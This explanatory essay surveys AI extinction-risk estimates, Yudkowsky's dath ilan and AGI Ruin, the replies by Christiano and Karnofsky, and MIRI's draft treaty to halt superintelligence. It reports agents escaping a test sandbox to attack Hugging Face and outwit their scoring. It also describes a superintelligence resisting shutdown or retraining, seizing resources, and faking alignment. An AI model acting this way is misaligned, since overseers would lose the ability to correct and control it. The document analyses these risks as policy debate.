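# What an adequate civilizational response to AI risk would look like

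## What it means to call a response to AI risk adequate

Many people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) fear that it could end in catastrophe, and some of them judge governments and companies by what a sane or competent civilization would do about the danger. Such a standard is a benchmark, a stated account of what the world should do about AI risk that can be compared with what it actually does. A response is adequate by a given benchmark if it would reduce the risk to a level that the benchmark's author finds acceptable. This depends on how large the risk is, how much of it a measure would remove, and how much may remain, and authors disagree on all three.

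### The feared outcome

The catastrophe is a loss of human control over superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built such a system, but several companies are trying to. Their most capable products at any given time are called frontier models. Engineers create a frontier model by running a learning procedure over vast amounts of data, rather than by programming its behavior line by line. This takes a great deal of compute (the chips and processing used to train and run AI models) and produces a network whose inner workings the engineers understand poorly. Alignment is the task of making such a system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the building of superintelligence,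 said that the field is aiming at AI far smarter than all humans and does not know how to build it safely.

MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a badly aligned superintelligence would be dangerous, not merely useless, and starts from Stockfish, a chess program that no human can beat. Stockfish captures pieces because captures help it win, not out of hostility. A superintelligence with a long-range goal would treat people the same way if they were an obstacle to that goal. It would have reason to stop people from switching it off or retraining it, since either would make the goal less likely to be achieved. It would also have reason to acquire money, machines and influence, which help with almost any goal. If it planned and invented better than its opponents, they would lose, and humanity might die out or survive with no say over its future. The argument assumes that training will leave the system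 with goals its makers did not intend and that the system could overpower everybody who tried to stop it. One can doubt either assumption without doubting the other, and Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, is among those who think the whole prospect overblown.

AI systems have already overstepped their limits on a small scale. In July 2026, agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a closed environment during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated. According to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to outwit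 it. This is far from taking over the world, but the agents did go from pursuing a goal to ignoring the limits around it, and the larger argument depends on that step.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, would leave less time to notice and correct such behavior. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes the mechanism in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. An AI would only need to match the best humans at AI research, not at everything. A developer that had trained one such system could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it around the clock, which would immediately multiply its research workforce. The copies would then build a better researcher, and so on. Bengio thinks AI might then go from human level to superintelligence in months. The mathematician I. J. Good called this loop an intelligence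 explosion in the 1960s, and people inside the AI industry now discuss it too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has coauthors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

### How likely, and how soon

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, asking how likely future advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest round the median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%, as the Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, and the essayist Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything. AI Impacts published these results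 in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and staff of the frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the same question to 241 AI models. Their agreement with the researchers adds little evidence, since such models are trained on what people have written.

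The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports lower figures from a panel of AI experts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about a narrower event, an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. If AI stays a capable assistant to human workers through 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. A takeover that killed 10% of people or fewer would not count, so part of the gap between these figures and the AI Impacts figure comes from the difference in questions.

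Some individuals give much higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an estimate of about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. MIRI's research leadership says upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the period up to 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others called the evidence very weak, and others declined to give a number, according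 to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade is "not an unreasonable estimate", but said in the same interview that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", as quoted in International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

These numbers are not directly comparable because they rest on different assumptions about how the world will respond. MIRI and Williams assume that there will be no serious response. Most of the others don't specify whether there will be one, and a reader commenting on Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimists must be counting on governments to ban or curb the technology. If so, their optimism is not a reason to do nothing, because it depends on governments acting.

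*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples each year. Researchers' forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2016, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061; by the end of 2024, that date had moved to 2042. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, they said 2098, and nobody has a good explanation for the gap. An academic AI researcher writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that it is now very hard to name a concrete task that colleagues feel sure AI will not manage soon. Still, 69.6% of the 103 AI researchers surveyed by the news site Cybernews in October 2026 thought that superintelligence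 would take a technological breakthrough, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*.

### One delay, two verdicts

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the estimate of extinction risk matters. Suppose that delaying the most advanced AI by six months would remove a tenth of whatever extinction risk there is, and that this AI would prevent one death in twenty. About 60 million people die each year, so the delay would result in 1.5 million deaths that the AI would have prevented.

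If the risk is 0.1%, the delay lowers it by a tenth, or 0.01 percentage points, which saves 800,000 lives in expectation in a world of 8 billion people. That is fewer than the 1.5 million lives lost to the delay, so the delay looks excessive. If the risk is 50%, the delay lowers it by 5 percentage points and saves 400 million lives in expectation, and the 1.5 million lost looks trivial by comparison. With these numbers, the lives saved equal the lives lost at a risk of about 0.19%.

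If the risk of extinction is 50%, a six-month delay that removes a tenth of it still leaves a 45% risk, which hardly anybody would accept. The delay is well worth making but nowhere near adequate. The assumption that it removes a tenth of the risk matters just as much as the starting figure. MIRI expects that alignment could take several generations of researchers, and anyone who agrees will think that six months removes almost none of the risk.

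Whether a response is adequate also depends on how much risk an author will tolerate. Bengio wants the probability of extinction to be infinitesimal. The exact estimate of the risk matters less to someone with that aim. Another commenter on Hanania's essay argued that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, because either would have to fall by a few orders of magnitude.

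### Five ways of setting a benchmark

Some authors, including MIRI cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky, describe how an imagined competent society would behave. These descriptions can cover things that policy documents don't, such as whom people listen to and how they react to a warning. But the author decides what the society believes about the risk, so a reader who doubts the danger can dismiss the whole description.

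One merit of a detailed plan is that it is easier to criticize. MIRI outlines such a plan in its proposal for an international "off switch" for frontier AI. Governments would identify everyone doing frontier AI work, track the hardware, confine advanced projects to a limited number of monitored sites and agree in advance on who can order a shutdown. Critics can then ask whether tracking the hardware is feasible. A plan also has to assume a level of political will, meaning the costs and restrictions governments and companies will accept to reduce the risk, and events can quickly make that assumption outdated.

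Economists and philosophers may prefer to calculate the optimal length of delay or research budget, beyond which any increase would do more harm than good. A full calculation includes the background risk, the yearly chance of a catastrophe from causes other than AI, which accumulates while AI is delayed. This risk is substantial. If AI advances rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The result is no more reliable than the probabilities used to calculate it, and those range from under 1% to over 90%.

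Others point to past cases in which people restrained dangerous technologies, which are good evidence that societies can do at least that much. Bengio uses the drug thalidomide and the fossil fuel industry to show why companies will not protect the public unprompted. But the conclusions depend heavily on which case is chosen, and an AI system, unlike a drug, could have a reason to resist being withdrawn from the market.

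Finally, one can judge actors by their own statements. In 2023 Bengio, Hinton and many other senior researchers signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A critic can ask whether the signatories and the institutions they lead act accordingly, without estimating the risk themselves. The weakness of this test is that actors can pass it by never making a promise, or by withdrawing one they made.

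### What the benchmarks ask for

Whatever the method, the same demands recur: slower development, international coordination and a large program of alignment research. Slowing down, which can mean anything from a few months' delay to a worldwide halt, gives researchers time. A developer or country that slows down alone uses up its lead time, the time it has for safety work before a rival catches up. This is why people call for coordination, and in particular for a verified slowdown, an agreed limit on the pace of development with a way for each party to check that the others comply. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies had asked for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier AI if the risks outpaced human oversight. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40% of researchers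 wanted slower progress on the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter would keep the present speed.

The research program has less support than one might expect among people worried about alignment. Bengio calls for a massive collective effort, but MIRI, which has worked on the problem for two decades, doubts that even a well-funded crash program would find solutions that work. MIRI thinks that too few people can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and that the promoters of each proposal have strong incentives to oversell it.

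Bengio separates alignment from what he calls the coordination problem, the politics of getting every company and country to act safely. If the world solved coordination perfectly, he writes, solving alignment "would not be an absolute necessity", because everyone could refrain from any experiment with a non-trivial chance of producing an uncontrolled system. Solving alignment would not remove the need for coordination, since a government that knew how to control a superintelligence could still use it to oppress people, and a careful developer's success does not stop a careless one. Coordination can therefore replace alignment research for as long as the coordination lasts, though the world would forgo the benefits that safe superintelligence might bring. An author who expects rivalry to continue has to ask for far more science, and sooner, than one who expects a treaty.

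### What a benchmark is for

An author may propose a benchmark only to explain their pessimism. MIRI's figure of over 90% depends on there being no aggressive response, so describing that response and comparing it with what governments are doing helps explain the figure. The benchmark can serve this purpose even if nobody could meet it.

If the benchmark is to serve as a goal, there has to be a way to reach it from the present, and it helps if the early steps are worth taking even if the later ones fail. MIRI recommends its off switch partly for this reason, since the same machinery could stop smaller accidents, such as a flood of false information from bots during a health emergency.

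Blaming people for falling short of a benchmark makes the further claims that they knew of the danger, could have acted otherwise and would have made a difference by doing so. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that staff at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". A company could use that race as an excuse, because stopping alone might only give a rival the lead. But according to SMARTmania, Irving thinks that the companies overestimate how far they face a pure coordination problem, and that they could stop unilaterally. If he is right, one can blame a company for continuing even when there is no treaty.

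## Yudkowsky's imagined competent civilization

Eliezer Yudkowsky has invented a society, dath ilan, that takes the danger of AI as seriously as he thinks it deserves. According to an online forum's reference entry, also titled *dath ilan*, it is a parallel Earth whose people are much better than us at coordinating and whose technology is about as advanced as ours, or slightly behind. It first appeared in an April Fool's post in which Yudkowsky claimed to be an average person from that world with no original ideas of his own. He has since written several stories about its people and changed some of its history.

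### How dath ilan handles AI

*How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the relevant passages. In one, the head of the Keepers, whose job is to think about ideas too dangerous for general circulation, calls a secret meeting with the nine top legislators. They summon the 324 representatives to a closed emergency session. She tells the representatives that the universe has turned out to be more dangerous than people had hoped, and that civilization must turn much of its effort from thriving to surviving. She asks them to slow or halt several major technologies and to allow far more electronic surveillance than anybody had ever considered. She also asks that about a fifth of the world's smart people, present and future, pretend to burn out or retire and join a secret project under maximum security. She does not tell the representatives why, because nobody has yet set up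 a way to stop the information from spreading.

Ordinary dath ilani never learn of the danger. In the April Fool's post, Yudkowsky's character recalls that nobody at home talked about advanced machine intelligence and that computing stalled about ten years before he left. He guesses that the people in charge could have built faster chips and chose not to. He thinks they did publicize some abstract decision theory so that as many people as possible would check the theory their AI developers were using. A character in a later story has noticed that the Keepers bet against certain policies in prediction markets, where people bet on a policy's results. One such policy was to teach children more computer science, and the only reason the Keepers gave was that people would later vote it a bad idea. He admits that this secrecy has a drawback, since corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilization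 the same way.

Since nobody outside the project can build a powerful AI, the project has no rival and can take as many generations as it needs. The dath ilani freeze nearly all their dead in the hope of reviving them, and markets in which the Keepers may trade put the chance of revival at 97%. Revival depends on civilization surviving AI, so alignment must have at least a 97% chance of success, and Yudkowsky has confirmed this reading. Because dath ilan is fictional, the figure is informative only about Yudkowsky, who evidently thinks that people could solve alignment if they went about it properly.

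### What surviving worlds have

Yudkowsky makes a similar comparison without the fiction in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, an essay he published in 2022 and revised in 2025. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a human can. Most of the essay argues that aligning AGI is too hard for today's researchers under two constraints. The first AI able to kill everybody has to be safe on the first try, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Researchers also have limited time, because he expects five other developers to reach that level within two years of the leader. He writes that either constraint alone would threaten humanity. He thinks we would work out which ideas succeed if we had a century and unlimited retries.

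According to the essay, only a complete worldwide halt to hardware and software progress would lift the time limit. Dath ilan more or less does this, but it still gets only one try.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AI that did the one big task needed to stop others from building a dangerous AI, as long as it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Bengio, whose target is far stricter, would be unlikely to consider that adequate.

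The essay names several marks of a world that survives:

- It has plans. In 2022 Yudkowsky specified a written plan, not a secret one, already in place for decades, and said that Earth had no plan at all. The 2025 version drops that accusation but still says that surviving worlds have plans.
- Key people look for the flaws in their own plans. On Earth they propose solutions and leave it to somebody else to prove them wrong.
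- It started work on its lethal problems earlier.
- Half of the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment, and made real progress there.
- Anyone who points out a possible planet-killing problem gets either a plan for solving it or a reason why it won't happen. On Earth they get a shrug and hear that we must wait for experimental evidence.

He adds that nobody trying to build AGI looks for flaws as diligently as engineers check an ordinary bridge.

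An outsider can check whether a plan exists or how many physicists have changed fields. It is harder to check whether the demand for real progress has been met. Yudkowsky thinks the field cannot recognize progress, so he gives no weight to its reports, and it is unclear whose judgment he would accept instead.

The marks also fit dath ilan poorly. Surviving worlds discuss lethal dangers openly, and in the 2022 version normal geniuses raise them as a matter of course, while dath ilan hides the subject from nearly everyone. Because string theory is a small specialty, moving half its recruits, as surviving worlds do, takes far less effort than dath ilan's secret hiring of a fifth of all smart people. Yudkowsky also expects many of the worlds that meet his marks to die anyway, whereas dath ilan nearly always wins. The claim that Earth falls short of Yudkowsky's standard is therefore ambiguous.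 A public debate about AI risk, for example, brings Earth closer to the world of the essay but further from dath ilan.

### Counting progress in doublings

A couple of months before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to lose and that people should help it die with more dignity. He published this around April Fool's Day under a half-joking title, but he meant the reasoning. He defined dignity as the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that humanity survives. With base-2 logarithms, each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity.

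| Chance of survival | Odds | Log-odds (base 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.6 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | −5.6 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | 2 to 1 | 1.0 |
| 97% | 32 to 1 | 5.0 |

Going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival is worth one bit, and so is going from 50% to 67%. On this scale, a world with a 1% chance is between eleven and twelve doublings of the odds away from dath ilan. A project that achieves one doubling covers a measurable part of that distance, even though the world will still probably end.

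The two steps differ greatly in expected lives saved. With 8 billion people, the first saves 80 million and the second about 1.4 billion. Yudkowsky counts them equally because he thinks that his own view of the problem may be wrong and that a well-prepared world can make better use of a lucky surprise. Suppose a project raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, and alignment then proves so much easier than expected that the odds rise 99-fold. The chance would now be 50% without the project and 67% with it. The project would then be worth 17 percentage points, provided it still doubles the odds when the problem is easy. It might not, since an easy problem may make the project unnecessary.

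The measure also discourages wishful thinking. A person who believes that everyone is doomed unless some lucky assumption holds may decide to act as if it holds. Yudkowsky warns that people who do this rarely stop at one assumption, and soon they are planning for a world nothing like the real one. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who disputes much of *AGI Ruin*, agrees with him here. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he writes that someone to whom things look doomed should try to maximize the log-odds of success, because even if alignment proves easy, they would probably have guessed wrong about how. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the goal for the sake of argument but objects to the slogan as too depressing to help anyone reach it.

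Two people can agree that a project doubles the odds of survival even if one starts from 1% and the other from 50%, which is useful because estimates in the field vary so widely. But nobody can observe those odds before or after a project, so the size of any project's contribution remains a guess.

### From falling short to dying

Earth could be much less competent than dath ilan and still survive. The conclusion that we will probably die depends on the further premise that only a highly competent response is enough.

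Alignment might be easy enough for a response as poor as Earth's to succeed, hard enough that only a civilization like dath ilan would manage it, or too hard even for dath ilan. Yudkowsky's 97% figure for dath ilan leaves 3% for the last case, but it doesn't determine how to divide the 97% between the other two. Earth's chance is the probability of the first case. If that is 2%, we will almost certainly die. If it is 50%, we have an even chance, and becoming as competent as dath ilan would add another 47 percentage points.

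The argument for doom depends on the technical part of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky argues that a careful developer cannot settle for a weak, safe AI, because somebody else will soon build a strong one. The developer has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else. His deliberately exaggerated example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He argues that any AI capable of this would be inherently dangerous, and that many of its possible failures, such as pretending to be aligned, would not show up in weaker systems. If all of this is true, half-measures achieve almost nothing, but a mediocre effort has some chance if weaker AIs can gradually make the world safer or if developers can learn most of what they need from them.

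### Christiano's reply

Christiano's opinion of the world is not much higher than Yudkowsky's. He thinks there is a good chance governments and companies would respond totally unproductively even if everyone agreed about the risk. In 2019 he gave humanity even odds of rising to a challenge like this, and its handling of COVID lowered his confidence. He also concedes that few researchers work on the problems that matter most, and that it would be better to have a clearer plan further in advance.

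Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about what follows. He writes that surviving worlds don't have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for, and that Yudkowsky lacks a clear picture of what successful plans look like in real life. Christiano expects no pivotal act. He thinks aligned AIs could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and using the resources and opportunities that would otherwise let an unaligned AI grow explosively. He expects AI to be useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. If it can double the pace of AI research, it can probably greatly speed up alignment research too.

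He agrees that the first critical try has to succeed, but thinks researchers can still learn something useful from earlier failures. The Hugging Face attack partly supports this view, since investigators were able to study the agents' behavior afterwards. However, a remedy for those agents might not work on a far more capable system.

Christiano also questions how Yudkowsky can know that alignment is so hard. He argues that society has spent very little effort on it, and that MIRI's failure to solve it is weak evidence of difficulty because MIRI could not solve most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. This is a good objection to near-certainty that alignment is very hard, but it is not evidence that alignment is easy, and Christiano doesn't claim it is. He says that we mostly don't know, that alignment may well be very hard, and that we may fail even if it is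 easy. By his own account, he states most of his disagreements without argument.

### Karnofsky's case for muddling through

Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described in *Success without dignity* (2023) how a poor response might succeed. He assumed that the groups worried about AI takeover would not grow in size or influence and would have no surprising insights. Even so, he put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%.

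In the first stage of his story, companies build AIs of roughly human ability that happen to be safe. These AIs have learned human concepts from human text, including the idea of doing what a supervisor wants, and a little more training might get them to act on that idea. Companies might also use AIs to look for faults in other AIs, or pay people to provoke bad behavior, if only to avoid lawsuits. In the second stage, the safe AIs greatly outnumber any dangerous ones. They do alignment research, find and patch security holes, or demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict rules.

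The first stage looks less promising now than when he wrote. He was reassured that the best models of the time had received only tiny amounts of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a system for results and may accidentally reward deception. He guessed that the situation would get worse, and companies have since made reinforcement learning a much larger part of training.

Karnofsky considers three reasons why the story might fail. AI could go far beyond human ability before anyone has safe human-level systems to help. It may be very hard to reach even human-level ability without giving an AI dangerous ambitions of its own. Attack may also be so much easier than defense that a few misaligned AIs could defeat many aligned ones. He considers each less than 50% likely, but together they could still make the story likely to fail. If each independently had a 40% chance of being right,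 and any one were enough to make the story fail, the story would have only a 22% chance of holding true. That is consistent with both his figure of more than 10% and probable doom.

He also argues from experience that successful human ventures generally look like "dumpster fires" up close, including the eradication of smallpox and the organizations he helped build. A bednet full of holes may still protect someone from malaria. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers failure from mess alone. But failed ventures look like dumpster fires too, so mess is poor evidence of either success or failure.

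If success can depend largely on luck, a single plan is less necessary, and Karnofsky prefers what he calls a playbook, a set of measures that each help a little even if the others go badly. He names alignment research, standards with monitoring, information security, and a successful, careful AI company. A loose voluntary standard could become hard for companies to refuse once several had adopted it, and governments might later write it into law. Better security could make stealing a powerful AI take months. He calls the careful company the riskiest of the four, since an AI company can do almost unlimited harm, and he discloses that his wife is the president of Anthropic.

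Karnofsky gave higher odds in a later interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Wiblin reports that Karnofsky sees roughly even odds of things going well if we remain reckless, though he thinks we are taking far more risk than we should. One chapter of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* is titled "The world is handling AGI about as badly as possible". Karnofsky gives those odds despite rating the world's response as nearly the worst possible, so we can't infer how likely we are to die from the quality of the response alone.

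### What Yudkowsky's side answers

Yudkowsky does not seem to have answered either man point by point, but the 2025 version of *AGI Ruin*, which came after their replies, keeps the premises both men reject.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about learning from experience than Christiano suggests. Yudkowsky grants that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but he doubts that they can foresee every later problem and reproduce it in a safe form accurately enough for the solution to carry over.

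Yudkowsky and Christiano differ more sharply on whether AI can help. Yudkowsky argues that if people can fully check an AI's plan for saving the world, the AI is too weak to have found a plan that would work. Christiano replies that in almost every field, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Mathematics supports Christiano, since people can check proofs they could never have written. But an AI's plan would be harder to check than a proof if the AI were trying to get it past the people checking it.

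*Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a forum essay, makes a different argument against the hope of muddling through. Its author expects that even if AI improves gradually and fairly benignly, most ordinary human interests will die out within a few decades unless the safeguards are perfect, but claims only moderate confidence. If this is right, surviving the first powerful AIs, as in Karnofsky's story, would only postpone the loss.

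Yudkowsky did not originally offer dath ilan as something to aim for. In September 2021 he took questions in an online chat, which MIRI later published, and said that the main obstacle was technical. A participant objected that it sounded like a coordination problem, since humanity could agree not to build AGI. Yudkowsky answered that he had written fiction about a world that shut down progress in computing and made powerful computers only in one hidden base, but that "Earth was never going to go down that route." By 2024 MIRI expected to give policy and public communication a higher priority than research, and it has since drafted a treaty under which governments would publicly halt the development of superintelligence.

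## A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, and a pause built into chips

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), describes a worldwide halt in enough detail that a government lawyer could object to individual clauses. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely. Their standard is far stricter than Yudkowsky's in *AGI Ruin*, where he would accept almost even odds of mass death.

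Calls for a halt came before the draft. In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite pause* notes that Yudkowsky wanted an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs. In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on building superintelligence, to be lifted only once most scientists agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Scher and colleagues quote the statement and wanted to show what such a ban could look like in practice. The statement did not commit its signatories to chip inspections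 or limits on research, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for MIRI's version.

### Who joins and who decides

The United States and China would found the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and everyone else continued, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to recruit every country by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and would turn to sanctions if those offers failed. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is especially difficult to include because its status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Taiwan has not joined but says it considers binding.

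The two founders would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others and would act only by consensus. A technical body under the council would run the inspections. Its director could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Either founder could therefore block a permanent tightening of the limits, which is a serious weakness if better algorithms mean the limits have to keep falling.

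### Which training runs the draft bans

The draft measures a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that the chips carry out.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval, then monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

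The ban's limit on training compute is lower than what developers already use for some models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by then between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models but not substantially retrain them.

For a run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over all its code and training data for inspection. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also grant exemptions, even for runs above the ban threshold, for things like medical technology, self-driving cars and safety evaluations.

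The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* presents the difficulty of verifying frontier capability as the decisive objection to a pause. Scher and colleagues partly agree. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They limit computation instead, because inspectors can count it, although it is only a rough guide to capability.

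### How governments would find the chips

The rules would apply to any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Governments would have 120 days to locate all such clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. Companies would keep ownership of their chips and could still run existing models on them.

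The authors chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hobbyist could train small models freely but would find a banned run impractical.

Smaller clusters of chips are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. For small clusters, governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and informants. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold.

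### Research, violations and the end of the ban

The draft also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable with the same hardware, and research that would help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues say that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections.

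The coalition would presume that anyone who broke the training limits without authorization was trying to build superintelligence. It would respond first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, wording that could cover sabotage or military force. The coalition would treat countries outside the treaty the same way, because the authors consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. Gathering chips in known places would make them easier to disable.

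The ban has no end date. The conditions for lifting it might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, general agreement that the field's methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They prefer to prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders could end the ban early. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher contrasted this approach with plans for US companies to race ahead of China, which he said would leave only a couple of months for safety work.

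An early end may be harder to arrange than this suggests, because raising the training limits would need the consent of both founders. One could keep the limits in place after the other had decided they were unnecessary. Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI for more than ten extra years, with no fixed expiry date, and he regards that possibility as a danger in itself.

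### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean forgoing beneficial AI, giving up the US lead, risking leaks of secrets through inspections, and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They accept these drawbacks because they think racing toward superintelligence is more dangerous.

Investors have already reacted to talk of a slowdown. On September 14, 2026, after several AI executives called for a coordinated slowdown, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, Intel's 6% and those of SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI, 11%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst at SemiAnalysis nevertheless expected that a pause would not materially slow the companies' growth, since existing models could continue to serve customers. MIRI's draft would also leave those models running, but its pause would last far longer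 than the one investors had in mind.

The United States would give up a short lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American companies closely. Either lead is much shorter than the decades that MIRI thinks alignment might take.

The authors also concede that a government could abuse the powers to centralize AI hardware, monitor training and track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeys it, which might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a forum essay, argues instead that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent tyranny. The case for the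 treaty depends largely on when one expects superintelligence. The treaty prevents an imminent concentration of power if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is many decades away, people would live under the surveillance long before it protected them from anything.

### A pause built into the hardware

MIRI's draft leaves in place the chips that can train frontier models and relies on inspectors to watch them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country willing to break the treaty openly might therefore build superintelligence before others could intervene. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but people would also lose the use of existing AI.

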